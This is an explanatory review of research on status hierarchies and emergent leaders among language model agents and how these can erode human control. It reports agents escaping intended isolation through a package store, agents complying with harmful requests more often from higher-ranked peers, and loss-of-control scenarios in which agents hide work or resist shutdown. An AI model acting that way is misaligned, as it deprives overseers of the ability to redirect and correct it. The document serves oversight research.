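# Spontaneous status hierarchies among language model agents and the loss of human control

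## What are status hierarchies and loss of control in groups of AI agents?

A status hierarchy in a group of AI agents is a ranking that shows in how the agents treat one another. They adopt some members' answers, cite them and accept tasks from them, while overlooking what other members contribute. Designers sometimes set up such a hierarchy, but it can also form unplanned as the agents work. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside effective human control and that people find control hard or impossible to regain. A hierarchy can make a group harder to control because, when most agents follow one member, a person who wants to redirect the group has to overcome that member's influence as well as correct any problems in the work.

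Sociologists have studied status among people since at least the 1940s, but research on status among AI agents is much newer. When Barkett (2026) took up the subject in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, researchers did not yet know whether such hierarchies arise among AI systems at all.

### Agents and the channels between them

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it answers a question and stops. A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can also take actions. On each pass, the model reads a text and writes its next step, such as a command to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model reads on the next pass. The loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished, the budget runs out, or somebody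 ends the run.

That text is the agent's context, which holds the original instructions, the record of the work so far and anything sent back by tools or other agents. A context has a limited length and is normally discarded when the run ends. Memory here means information stored outside the context that an agent can read later, such as a file of notes or a database table. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have quite different information. Barkett's experiments relied on this by using separate instances of a model with no shared memory or earlier context, so the prompt was each instance's only source of information about its partner. Messages from other agents also arrive as text in the same context as the instructions from the humans in charge, and the model's next step depends on how much weight each piece gets.

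Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described how a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had a file editor and a shell for running commands inside its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. The agents communicated through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work, and through Git, a system for merging changes into shared code. All this traffic passed through one gateway outside the sandboxes.

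Other groups use direct messages or forums. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) listed some commercial examples: messaging between separate Claude sessions, workplace chat channels that hold several companies' agents, and a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents fill one cart. The type of channel affects how long an agent's influence lasts. A direct message may reach only its recipient, but a note in a shared file or a forum post remains, so an agent that starts work the next day can read it after the writer's run has ended. Channels can also be unintended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found each other through a store of software packages.

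### Status, formal rank and dominance

Barkett, following sociologists, defines status as the position in a social hierarchy that results from accumulated acts of esteem, honour and respect. Nobody can observe respect in a language model, so for agents the definition has to rest on behaviour. An agent's status is its standing in a group, shown by how much others defer to it, cite it and take assignments from it.

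Deference means changing one's answer or action towards another agent's because of who that agent is. Measurements of deference can easily miss the reason for the change. Suppose an agent rates the tone of a film review at 4 out of 10, sees that its partner gave a 7, and moves to 6. The agent may have moved for reasons unrelated to rank, such as a second reading that favoured the higher score or a sensible policy of splitting the difference when two raters disagree. Identifying deference requires testing whether the same model moves more often, or further, towards a 7 from a high-ranking partner than towards a 7 from a low-ranking one. Barkett made this kind of comparison using the share of trials in which a model shifted its rating towards its partner's.

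A status hierarchy is a ranking by status that group members treat as real and that persists over time. A group of AI agents would show one if its members kept bringing disputed points to the same agent, even when the topic changed. Writing most of the messages for an hour or winning one argument is not enough to give an agent a place in the hierarchy.

Formal rank is a written position, such as a title or a place in a reporting line. It often goes together with status, but a lead agent whose assignments the helpers ignore has formal rank without status. Dominance is rank gained by force or by control of access. If only one of several coding agents can merge changes into the common version, the others have to satisfy it, regardless of how much they value its opinions. A supervisor can end this kind of dominance by changing a permission. Status is harder to remove because it depends on what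 is in the other agents' contexts and notes, which no single setting controls.

### Assigned, prompted and spontaneous ranks

In many published examples of hierarchy among agents, a designer wrote the ranks into the instructions. Martin's team had one lead and 999 helpers. Under the prompt, the lead was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and check with it when a task was unclear. A helper in such a team that does what the lead requests is following its prompt, so its compliance is very little evidence about status.

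Assigned ranks can be useful. In simulated everyday tasks, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents sharing a budget got better results when they had both a designated team leader and clearly stated priorities. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a designated safety lead restored safe behaviour to the level of a single agent on the same tasks. Neither result is evidence of whether agents would produce a leader on their own.

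In a second kind of case, the designer gives no agent authority over another but supplies a cue about status. Barkett introduced one model instance as "senior expert and team leader" and the other as "junior trainee". Both rated film reviews, and both were free to keep their first rating. The design comes from expectation states theory, a sociological account of how people form expectations of each other's competence from signs such as job titles. Such cues can affect more than ratings. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reported that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. The distinction between a status cue and assigned rank is blurred, because a model could reasonably read "team leader" as a job description.

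A spontaneous hierarchy arises from interaction among agents, without the designers assigning any rank or leading role. In the strict case, the designers also give no cues about status. An emergent leader is an agent that comes to direct others without being appointed. For example, Wijk and colleagues report that in the July 2026 incident, one agent became a key coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, although nobody had given it that role.

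A hierarchy among agents is spontaneous if the designers did not assign it, even if it has identifiable causes. Agents produce status cues as they interact, such as a name, a confident tone, a long record of posts or having arrived first. They also run on models that learned from human writing, which is full of bosses, experts and juniors, so a message written in the style of a project manager may draw the sort of reply that project managers usually get. Anyone who reports a spontaneous hierarchy should show the full prompts, because a single line about who leads would make it an assigned one.

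Some leaderless groups may stay disorganised instead of soon finding a leader. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

### What it means to lose control

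Researchers have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". These scenarios may involve one system or many, and may arise by accident or by intention. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature and found definitions too diverse to yield a common one, partly because some concern control and others concern oversight. Oversight is weaker than control because a person can watch a system without being able to change what it does.

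The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sets out a widely used distinction between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, either because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check or because people trust the results. Competition adds pressure to delegate, since a company that delegates more may get ahead of its rivals. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

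Active loss has received most of the attention. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 empirical studies and excluded passive loss. They counted control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps in validity, not that the risk is small. They organised the evidence under eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Researchers can look for all eight in a single system, and they do not include whether a group of agents follows a leader.

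Such a group can lead to either passive or active loss of control, even with the same rank order. A supervisor who stops reading the logs because the leading agent's summaries always look sensible is starting to lose control passively. The loss is active if the leading agent gets the others to hide their work from the supervisor.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the human end. They object that most writers on the subject never establish what control is, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion: nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Luck does not count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning. Being in control then has four requirements, which translate fairly directly to a person supervising a group of agents:

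- The supervisor can set goals and reset them while the work is under way.
- A control loop functions. The supervisor senses what the agents are doing, decides what should change, and intervenes.
- The supervisor has enough capacity for the disturbances that come up, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. One person reading the output of 1,000 agents may well not.
- The goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole.

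If any one of these fails, the supervisor can lose control, even if no agent gains it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where people lose the ability to do what they set out to do although no machine takes over the court. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) can already cause people to lose some control.

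For groups of agents, the test of setting and achieving goals seems the more useful starting point. The passive and active labels describe how control is lost, and in particular whether the systems worked against their overseers. A group that has settled on one agent's plan may be very hard to redirect even if it resists nobody, and the test covers that case.

This definition is broad enough to include an airline whose chatbot hands out discounts against company policy, so it doesn't distinguish minor losses of control from serious ones. Adding a scale that Uuk and colleagues summarise helps with this. The scale grades cases by severity (how many people a loss affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). It runs from deviation, which is low on both, to strict loss of control, which is high on both.

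Chin and colleagues also stress that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. The user of one agent may be unable to change what it is doing, while the company that runs the servers can stop it at any time. A supervisor may fail to get a file written properly but still be able to keep faulty code from reaching customers. Whether humans have lost control therefore depends on which humans and which goal are meant. The narrower notion of redirecting a group specifies both, because it means changing what the running agents are doing to what the responsible humans want.

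### Two levels of intervention

Suppose five coding agents share a codebase and a file of notes, and over an afternoon the other four come to follow agent 2, whose plan is bad. The supervisor can tell all five to stop following agent 2. This is a message-level intervention, which tries to redirect agents by sending them a message, such as an instruction, a correction or a new role. The supervisor can instead end agent 2's run. This is an infrastructure-level intervention, which changes what the agents run on. Other examples are cutting a channel, wiping shared memory and revoking access.

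The message works only if the other four agents act on it. Their contexts already hold hours of agent 2's proposals and their own agreement with them, and the message must still have an effect when one of them cites agent 2 again ten minutes later. The supervisor can end agent 2's run without its cooperation, but the plan stays in the notes file and in the other agents' contexts, and they may carry on with it. To remove the plan completely, the supervisor would also have to clear the notes and restart the other four agents, and would lose an afternoon of possibly good work. The supervisor must also know which channels exist, and people running agents do not always know this.

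Message-level measures, which work through what agents tell each other, vary in effectiveness. Jones found that having agents critique each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably bring teams back to the behaviour of a single agent. Appointing a safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification to the team. Jones attributes much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves the checking to the others. That would explain why naming a responsible agent helps more than adding conversation. However, Jones tested ways to set up a team, not whether a newly appointed safety lead could redirect a group that already follows another agent.

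The example of the five agents doesn't explain how agent 2 came to be followed, if nobody ranked it and its plan was no better than the rest. It also doesn't show when redirection fails, including whether messages stop working while infrastructure-level measures still work, and what it takes for those measures to fail too.

The third question is whether redirection can fail before anything wrong is visible. Suppose agent 2's plan had been good. The tests would pass, the supervisor would have no reason to step in, and the other four agents would get used to following agent 2. An instruction to stop might no longer work, but nobody would find out until someone gave it. The literature survey in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a broadly similar process called accumulative loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities gradually build up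 to a trigger point at which control is lost, as opposed to an overt and quick takeover.

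## Do language models defer to agents of higher rank?

Language models defer more to a higher-ranking agent when a designer writes the ranks into their prompts. The effect was large in one experiment with small models. In a broader experiment with six models, a high-ranking agent won arguments about 2 to 6 percentage points more often than a low-ranking one. Neither experiment let a ranking form on its own, so they don't show how four coding agents might come to follow a fifth that nobody put in charge. They do show how strongly models respond to the kinds of cues that could lead to such a ranking.

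### Expectation states theory

Barkett's experiment rests on expectation states theory, which sociologists developed to explain a pattern in small groups. People who begin a shared task as equals soon differ in how much they talk and how much influence they have. The differences tend to follow gender, race and occupation, even when these have no bearing on the task. Joseph Berger, Thomas Conner and M. Hamit Fisek set out the theory in a 1974 book, *Expectation States Theory*. In Barkett's summary, it describes a loop:

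1. Group members notice an attribute that their society associates with ability, such as a job title or a degree. Sociologists call this a status characteristic.
2. The attribute raises or lowers what members expect each person to contribute to the task.
3. Someone of whom the others expect a lot gets more chances to speak, makes more suggestions and sounds more confident. The group also judges that person's suggestions more favourably.
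4. That person therefore has more influence on the result. To the group, this looks like confirmation that the expectation was right, and the next round starts from a stronger expectation.

The person at the top is not necessarily better at the task. Reputation, rewards and feedback on performance also affect the expectations. Each has more influence when it is more relevant to the task, so a good track record can offset a modest title.

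Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch had already tested part of this loop in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (1972). They put pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel in separate booths and led each person to believe that the partner held a different rank, such as officer. The pairs then judged, 20 to 30 times, whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, and the rectangles were ambiguous enough that either answer was about equally likely. On each trial, participants chose an answer, saw the partner's choice and chose again. The researchers told them that they could take advice and that only the final answer mattered. Believing that the partner was an officer made people less likely to keep their first choice after a disagreement, although military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

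The participants never spoke to each other, so this experiment left out the competition for speaking time in step 3. That step would also work differently for AI agents. An agent on a message board can post without waiting its turn, so agents would compete to have others open their posts and act on them.

### Barkett's film-review experiment

Barkett adapted the rectangle experiment for language models. In each trial, two fresh instances read the same IMDB film review and rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Barkett then told each instance about its partner, including the partner's credentials in conditions that used them, and then showed it both ratings. Each instance could keep or change its own rating, and the prompt described considering the partner's view as "both legitimate and valuable". Barkett counted a change of more than 0.01 towards the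 partner's first rating as deference.

The two models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from April 2025, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older and weaker. Barkett ran about 500 trials in each of six conditions.

| Pair | Titles | How often each model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | One senior, one junior | Senior 24.1%, junior 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% and 44.1% |
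| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4.1-nano senior | GPT-4.1-nano 37.1%, GPT-3.5-turbo 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo senior | GPT-4.1-nano 77.1%, GPT-3.5-turbo 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | GPT-4.1-nano 75.7%, GPT-3.5-turbo 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | GPT-4.1-nano 75.8%, GPT-3.5-turbo 75.4% |

When both agents were copies of the same model, giving them different titles produced a gap of 35 percentage points, which almost disappeared when their titles were equal. This is the clearest result in the thesis because the copies differed only in what their prompts described.

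The mixed pairs are harder to interpret. Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh titles. On this explanation, GPT-3.5-turbo kept deferring at about 78% because disagreement from a stronger model is good evidence of a mistake, and a senior title could not override that. But the prompts did not identify the model behind the partner, so GPT-3.5-turbo had only a description and a single number to judge by. Also, when the titles were equal, GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its weaker partner almost as often as the weaker partner deferred to it, whereas a ranking by ability would have the weaker model defer clearly more often.

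There may be a simpler explanation in how Barkett scored deference. A model can move towards its partner's rating only if their first ratings differ, but Barkett calculated deference as a share of all trials. Two copies of one model probably give the same first rating quite often, and two different models probably do so less often. This difference alone would raise both rates in the mixed pairs.

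Comparing conditions that used the same pair is safer. A senior title cut GPT-4.1-nano's deference from 42.5% to 24.1% when it worked with its own copy, and from 75.7% to 37.1% when it worked with GPT-3.5-turbo. A junior title raised its deference by 15 percentage points with its own copy but hardly at all with GPT-3.5-turbo. Titles made almost no difference to GPT-3.5-turbo, which deferred between 74% and 78% of the time throughout. When title and ability conflicted, both models deferred about 75% of the time, much as the same pair did without titles.

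So in the mixed pairs, the title worked mainly by making the senior model less likely to change its position. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found a similar mechanism in discussions among several agents, where those in authoritative roles kept their positions while ordinary agents were flexible. The role labels produced this pattern even when the experimenters controlled the content of the conversation. Roles that suggested expertise or personal standing had more influence than those based only on formal office. This matters for supervisors because a leading agent that rarely revises its view can pull a group towards its plan even if the other agents defer no more than usual.

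### A response to cues

Barkett assigned the ranks, so the results do not show a hierarchy forming spontaneously. The wording of the prompts also fairly clearly affected the results. In an earlier pilot, the prompts described a partner's credentials and experience, much as experiments with people do, and produced a gap of only 6 points. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if credentials had no effect (p = .23). Barkett then rewrote the prompts to name a team leader and a trainee and to specify whose judgement takes precedence, and this version produced the 35-point gap.

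Barkett takes the difference to mean that models respond more to explicit instructions about authority than to the social signals people pick up. That seems right for these models, since the prompt told the "junior" instance to give significant weight to its partner's judgement.

The design also prevented a hierarchy from developing. Every trial used new instances and ended after one exchange, so no agent could build a reputation, and the confirming step of the loop never took place. Each trial also had only two agents, so no wider group could agree on who ranked where. Barkett adds that the models' training data almost certainly included accounts of Berger's experiments, so the models may have reproduced a finding from that data.

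The age and size of the models limit the results further. Companies now run agents on models several generations ahead of GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo. Barkett also capped each rating at ten tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for a number but not for written reasoning about which rating fits the review better. The experiment is good evidence that a few lines about rank can change what a model does with otherwise identical information, but a poor guide to how far a current agent would defer after reading the code and running the tests.

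### Bosses and subordinates in conversation

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested more models in longer exchanges. They used six models, ranging from small ones with about 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Burton's news report describes this research. They cast agents in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, or lead developer and junior developer, and gave each agent a short personal description. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

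The researchers looked for four patterns known from studies of people. Two concern how speakers talk:

- **Pronouns.** People with more power tend to use "we" more and "I" less. Four of the six models did the same, and the GPT models did so most strongly. When GPT-4.1 played the boss, first-person plural pronouns made up 3.7% of its words, against 2.9% when it played the subordinate.
- **Language coordination.** Speakers, especially those of lower rank, drift towards their partner's style. The researchers compared the use of eight types of word, such as articles and quantifiers. Most models adapted to their partners at either rank. Subordinates adapted slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Burton's statement that lower-status agents were more likely to coordinate goes further than the data.

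The other two patterns concern deference directly. To test persuasion, Vijjini and colleagues had the agents continue existing persuasive dialogues from their opening turns, with either the boss or the subordinate as the persuader. To test harmful compliance, one agent asked the other for something a model should refuse. Some of these requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke. GPT-5 then judged whether the persuasion or the request had succeeded.

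| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a boss | Complied with a subordinate's harmful request | Complied with a boss's harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
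| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Every model gave in to the boss more often. The gaps are far smaller than Barkett's, although some are large in proportion. GPT-4.1, for example, complied with a boss's harmful request 1.6 times as often as with a subordinate's. The numbers also depend on GPT-5's verdicts, which human annotators agreed with in roughly four cases out of five. GPT-5 could probably tell from the conversation who outranked whom, so its own response to rank may have affected the scores.

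Larger models responded less to rank. The persuasion gap was 6.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 1.6 points for the 70-billion version, and the Qwen and Mistral families also showed smaller gaps at larger sizes. This is another reason not to assume that Barkett's 35 points apply to current agents. But GPT-5 still had a gap of 2.5 points.

The effect of rank shrank slightly as the agents talked. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the persuasion gap fell from 5.9 points at turn 5 to 5.1 points at turn 15, and the other models also showed a slight decline. If expectations were self-fulfilling within a conversation, the gap should have widened. Fifteen turns between two agents may be too few for that to happen, and a pair has no onlookers who could learn whom to follow. Still, the decline is mild evidence that a title has most of its effect early, when the agents have little other information.

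Vijjini and colleagues see a trade-off between realism and safety. A model that plays a nurse in a training exercise should probably talk to the doctor as a nurse would, but the same sensitivity to rank could lead it to go along with a dangerous order. Burton reports that the researchers want developers to consider this in safety tests and add safeguards. Their own data suggest that realistic speech and excessive deference are fairly loosely linked, since Qwen 2.5 7B showed no pronoun effect but had some of the largest gaps in persuasion and compliance.

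They also argue that deference comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, rather than from the later training that makes it an assistant. Their evidence is that results were similar after each of two successive stages of this later training. The second stage is therefore unlikely to have created the effect, but the first stage could have, because they did not test the models before any assistant training.

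Some deference is useful. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that cues about expertise help when the expert is right, and defines authority deference bias as influence beyond what an authority's evidence would justify. Neither Barkett nor Vijjini and colleagues measured whether the high-ranking agent was more often correct, so the gaps they report show how much rank influenced the models but not how many mistakes it caused.

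### Where a peer's message ranks

In both experiments, the designer told the models each agent's rank. Developers train models to give a designer's instructions more weight than text from other sources, which complicates any comparison with a group in which one agent starts giving orders without being assigned a higher rank.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model that treated everything in its context alike could not distinguish a user's instruction from one that an attacker had slipped into a document. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a priority order among sources of instructions. Unlike a status hierarchy, it ranks sources by their role in the system, and developers set it in advance.

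OpenAI publishes its order of authority, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command, in the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the developers' constraints. Tool outputs carry no authority by default.

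*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the rule more formally. It uses five levels, from highest to lowest:

- L₀: the platform's rules
- L₁: the developer's system prompt, which sets up the application
- L₂: settings for an individual user
- L₃: the user's message
- L₄: data and tool outputs

For any two levels Lᵢ and Lⱼ with i < j, the model must follow both levels' instructions if they are compatible, and only Lᵢ's if they conflict. With five levels, the model has to get all ten pairs right.

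Language models can be trained on instructions that deliberately conflict. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a language model rewrote half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. The model being trained earned a reward when it worked out which instruction had priority, rejected the conflicting part of the request and still helped with the rest.

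Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers that build on Claude) and users. When one Claude instance directs subagents, it counts as their operator or user, so in a team with an appointed lead, the helpers should follow the lead. The lead should treat what they send back as information, even if it contains instructions. Claude should be courteous to agents that are not its principals as long as they are courteous too, but it does not have to do what they ask.

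A peer that nobody appointed belongs at the bottom of this order. Its messages usually arrive when an agent reads a shared file or a forum, so they look like tool output. The agent should treat the peer's instructions as information about what the peer wants, even if the peer claims to be in charge. Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement when roles are ambiguous, and expects to give more detailed guidance on systems with many agents.

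In practice, information and instructions are hard to tell apart. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that the same words can be an instruction in one context but not in another. For example, a peer that writes "module 3 still has no tests" may be reporting a fact or assigning a task.

The priority order also matters mainly when instructions conflict, and much of what one coding agent asks of another conflicts with nothing. Suppose agent 2 asks agent 4 to write the tests for module 3. The supervisor never ruled that out, and the work needs doing, so agent 4 can agree without breaking any rule. It can agree to the next ten requests for the same reason. A peer could gain a good deal of influence this way, much as agents in the July 2026 incident took assignments from other agents, without making any request that a model following the priority order would refuse.

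Models do not always follow the priority order, even where it applies. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported after the October 2026 revision. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that a model can give too much internal weight to a lower-priority request, so that an unsafe request overrides the system prompt. OpenAI checks its models against the Model Spec with 596 test prompts covering 225 points. Each prompt is a short conversation, so the results give a supervisor little evidence of how an agent will behave after reading a peer's messages for hours.

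Vijjini and colleagues ran a more relevant test, although they did not present it as one about priority. They added an instruction to the models' setup that was meant to suppress the effects of rank. With GPT-5, persuasion fell below 2% and harmful compliance to 0.3% or less, whichever agent was asking. Subordinates had persuaded GPT-5 in 15.7% of conversations without the instruction, so it made the model resist nearly all persuasion, not just the influence of rank. A team of agents that behaved like this would also ignore a colleague who had found a real bug. Much of the effect of rank remained in the smaller models, where the persuasion gap fell from 6.1 to 4.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.9 to 4.4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers also gave the instruction before the conversation began, whereas a supervisor who wants to redirect a running group has to give it after the agents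 have already started following someone.

Current priority orders also give little guidance on which of two peers to believe. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing training for assigning authority through a few fixed labels, such as system, user and tool. Under those labels, a thousand agents posting to one forum all have equal authority. If agent 2 and agent 5 propose incompatible plans and the supervisor has expressed no preference, the order gives agent 4 no reason to prefer one plan over the other. Agent 4 has to decide on the merits of the plans or on cues about the agents that wrote them, such as a confident tone or a claim of experience.

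## Do leaders appear when no agent is given a rank?

Leaders do appear among unranked agents, but they are rare in the best evidence. The largest set of logs covers 707 runs in which agents shared a forum and had no assigned roles. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of them. Other experiments report leaders more often, partly because their criteria for a leader are easier to meet, such as receiving a lot of messages.

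### Measures of hierarchy

The most direct measure of leadership is each agent's share of the instructions that agents address to named teammates. This counts attempts to lead, so researchers also have to check whether anyone complied. When there are few instructions, one agent can also have a large share by chance. If eight instructions came at random from five agents, the busiest agent would write about 40% of them on average, twice an equal share.

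Counting the messages each agent receives is easier and identifies hubs, but a hub may not be a leader. An agent that collects everyone's data receives many messages even if it directs nobody.

Neither count gives a full ranking. Biologists who study animal groups use Landau's linearity index, which H. G. Landau introduced in 1951:

h = 12/(n³ − n) · Σ(V − (n − 1)/2)²

Here n is the number of agents and V is the number of others that a given agent outranks. The average V is always (n − 1)/2, so the sum measures how far the agents are from being equal in rank. The factor in front scales the result so that a perfect rank order gives h = 1. To apply the index to language model agents, a researcher has to decide which agent in each pair outranks the other, for example by checking which one more often adopts the other's answer.

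In small groups, h can be high by chance. Four agents form six pairs. If a coin flip settles each pair, there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes:

| Number of others each agent outranks | Outcomes | h |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 24 | 0.2 |

If a coin flip decides which agent outranks the other in each pair, the average Landau's h for four agents is (24 × 1.0 + 16 × 0.6 + 24 × 0.2)/64 = 0.6, where 1 is a perfect rank order. A perfect rank order appears in 37.5% of outcomes, and one agent outranks all three others in 50%. A clear pecking order among four agents may therefore be due to chance.

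Larger groups and repeated observations are much more informative. The average h expected by chance is 3/(n + 1), which is 0.27 for ten agents, and a perfect order among ten agents would arise by chance about once in 10 million tries. With four agents, a researcher can observe the group again the next day. Coin flips would reproduce the same order only once in 64 tries. The experiments below use their own measures instead of h, so their figures are not directly comparable.

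### Rare leaders on a shared forum

The 707 runs come from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested whether many small teams get better results than one large team or many agents working alone. Each agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and usually had 12 hours to improve a solution that software could score, such as a formal proof or a fast program for a graphics chip. A note told team members how many peers they had and how to use the forum. It suggested posting clear successes and failures but made posting and reading optional, and it did not mention leaders.

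The researchers analysed 166,831 posts from teams of 2 to 32 agents and found 149 runs with at least eight instructions to named teammates. The agent that gave the most instructions in a run typically wrote about a third of them, which is not far from what chance would give in a small team. The five runs that had a leader throughout all involved small teams working on the same task. The counts are approximate because the researchers searched for telltale words and refined the searches by reading samples. These searches would also miss an agent that led by posting good plans without naming anyone.

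Agents did not defer much to the agent with the best score at the time either. In the runs where the researchers checked this, that agent received 17.5% of the agreements addressed to teammates and 17.5% of the rejections. Its posts got somewhat more readers than average.

The teams still coordinated. On the task that produced the five leaders, once one agent started announcing experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same. In a run with nine agents, one of them set a new top score, and six of the other eight had submitted the same solution less than ten minutes later. Agents can copy whatever works regardless of who found it, so a supervisor who suspected a leader from this behavior could be wrong.

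### The run in which agent 2 took charge

Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full. Its five agents had to find the source of groundwater contamination by guessing nine numbers, such as the source's position and size. Each agent could test one guess every two minutes, so a duplicate guess wasted a turn. The agents therefore had a strong reason to divide up the search, which may be why all five leaders appeared on this task.

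After 1.4 hours, agent 4 found a much better answer than anyone had before. Eight minutes later, agent 2 thanked it, listed the settings that everyone should keep fixed and divided the remaining ones among the team. Over the next five hours, it did much of what a project manager does:

- It declared one direction of the search closed for everyone.
- When agents 0 and 1 disagreed, it ran a single test and announced in advance what each result would mean for them.
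- It queued up the next guesses and gave each one to a named teammate.

Agent 2 wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates, while an equal share would have been about 11. The other agents cited its posts as their plan and took the turns it gave them. The timestamps show that they did the work. Agent 3, for example, opened one assignment within about two minutes and submitted the guess about three minutes later.

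Agent 4, whose discovery had started all this, showed the clearest sign of deference. After agents 2 and 4 submitted the same guess, agent 2 told agent 4 to hold. Agent 4 agreed, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes. Fifty minutes later, agent 2 took over the step agent 4 had been waiting for, and agent 4 stood by again.

This is good evidence of an emergent leader, but weaker evidence of status. Agent 4 had a practical reason to wait, since collisions wasted turns, and nobody tested whether it would have obeyed the same order from agent 0. Agent 2 also stopped coordinating early, making its last coordinating post 6.7 hours into the 12-hour run. The team's best score was 60.3 when agent 2 took charge, 67.9 at that last post and 73.05 at the end, so the team kept improving without agent 2's direction. The team finished fourth of ten five-agent teams on this task.

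Larger groups or other models may produce leaders more readily. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes "an emergent hierarchy" in the July 2026 incident, in which an agent called PHASEONE[big] directed hundreds of others.

### Hubs in Silo-Bench

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, found leaders in more than a fifth of runs. They classed an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. In each run, they divided the data for an algorithmic problem among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could solve it alone, and required every agent to submit the complete answer. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number in a divided list, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, each agent may need data from all the others.

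| Level of task | Runs with a leader | Success with a leader | Success without a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 27.5% | 56.8% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 21.8% | 23.5% | 59.0% |
| Hardest | 23.8% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

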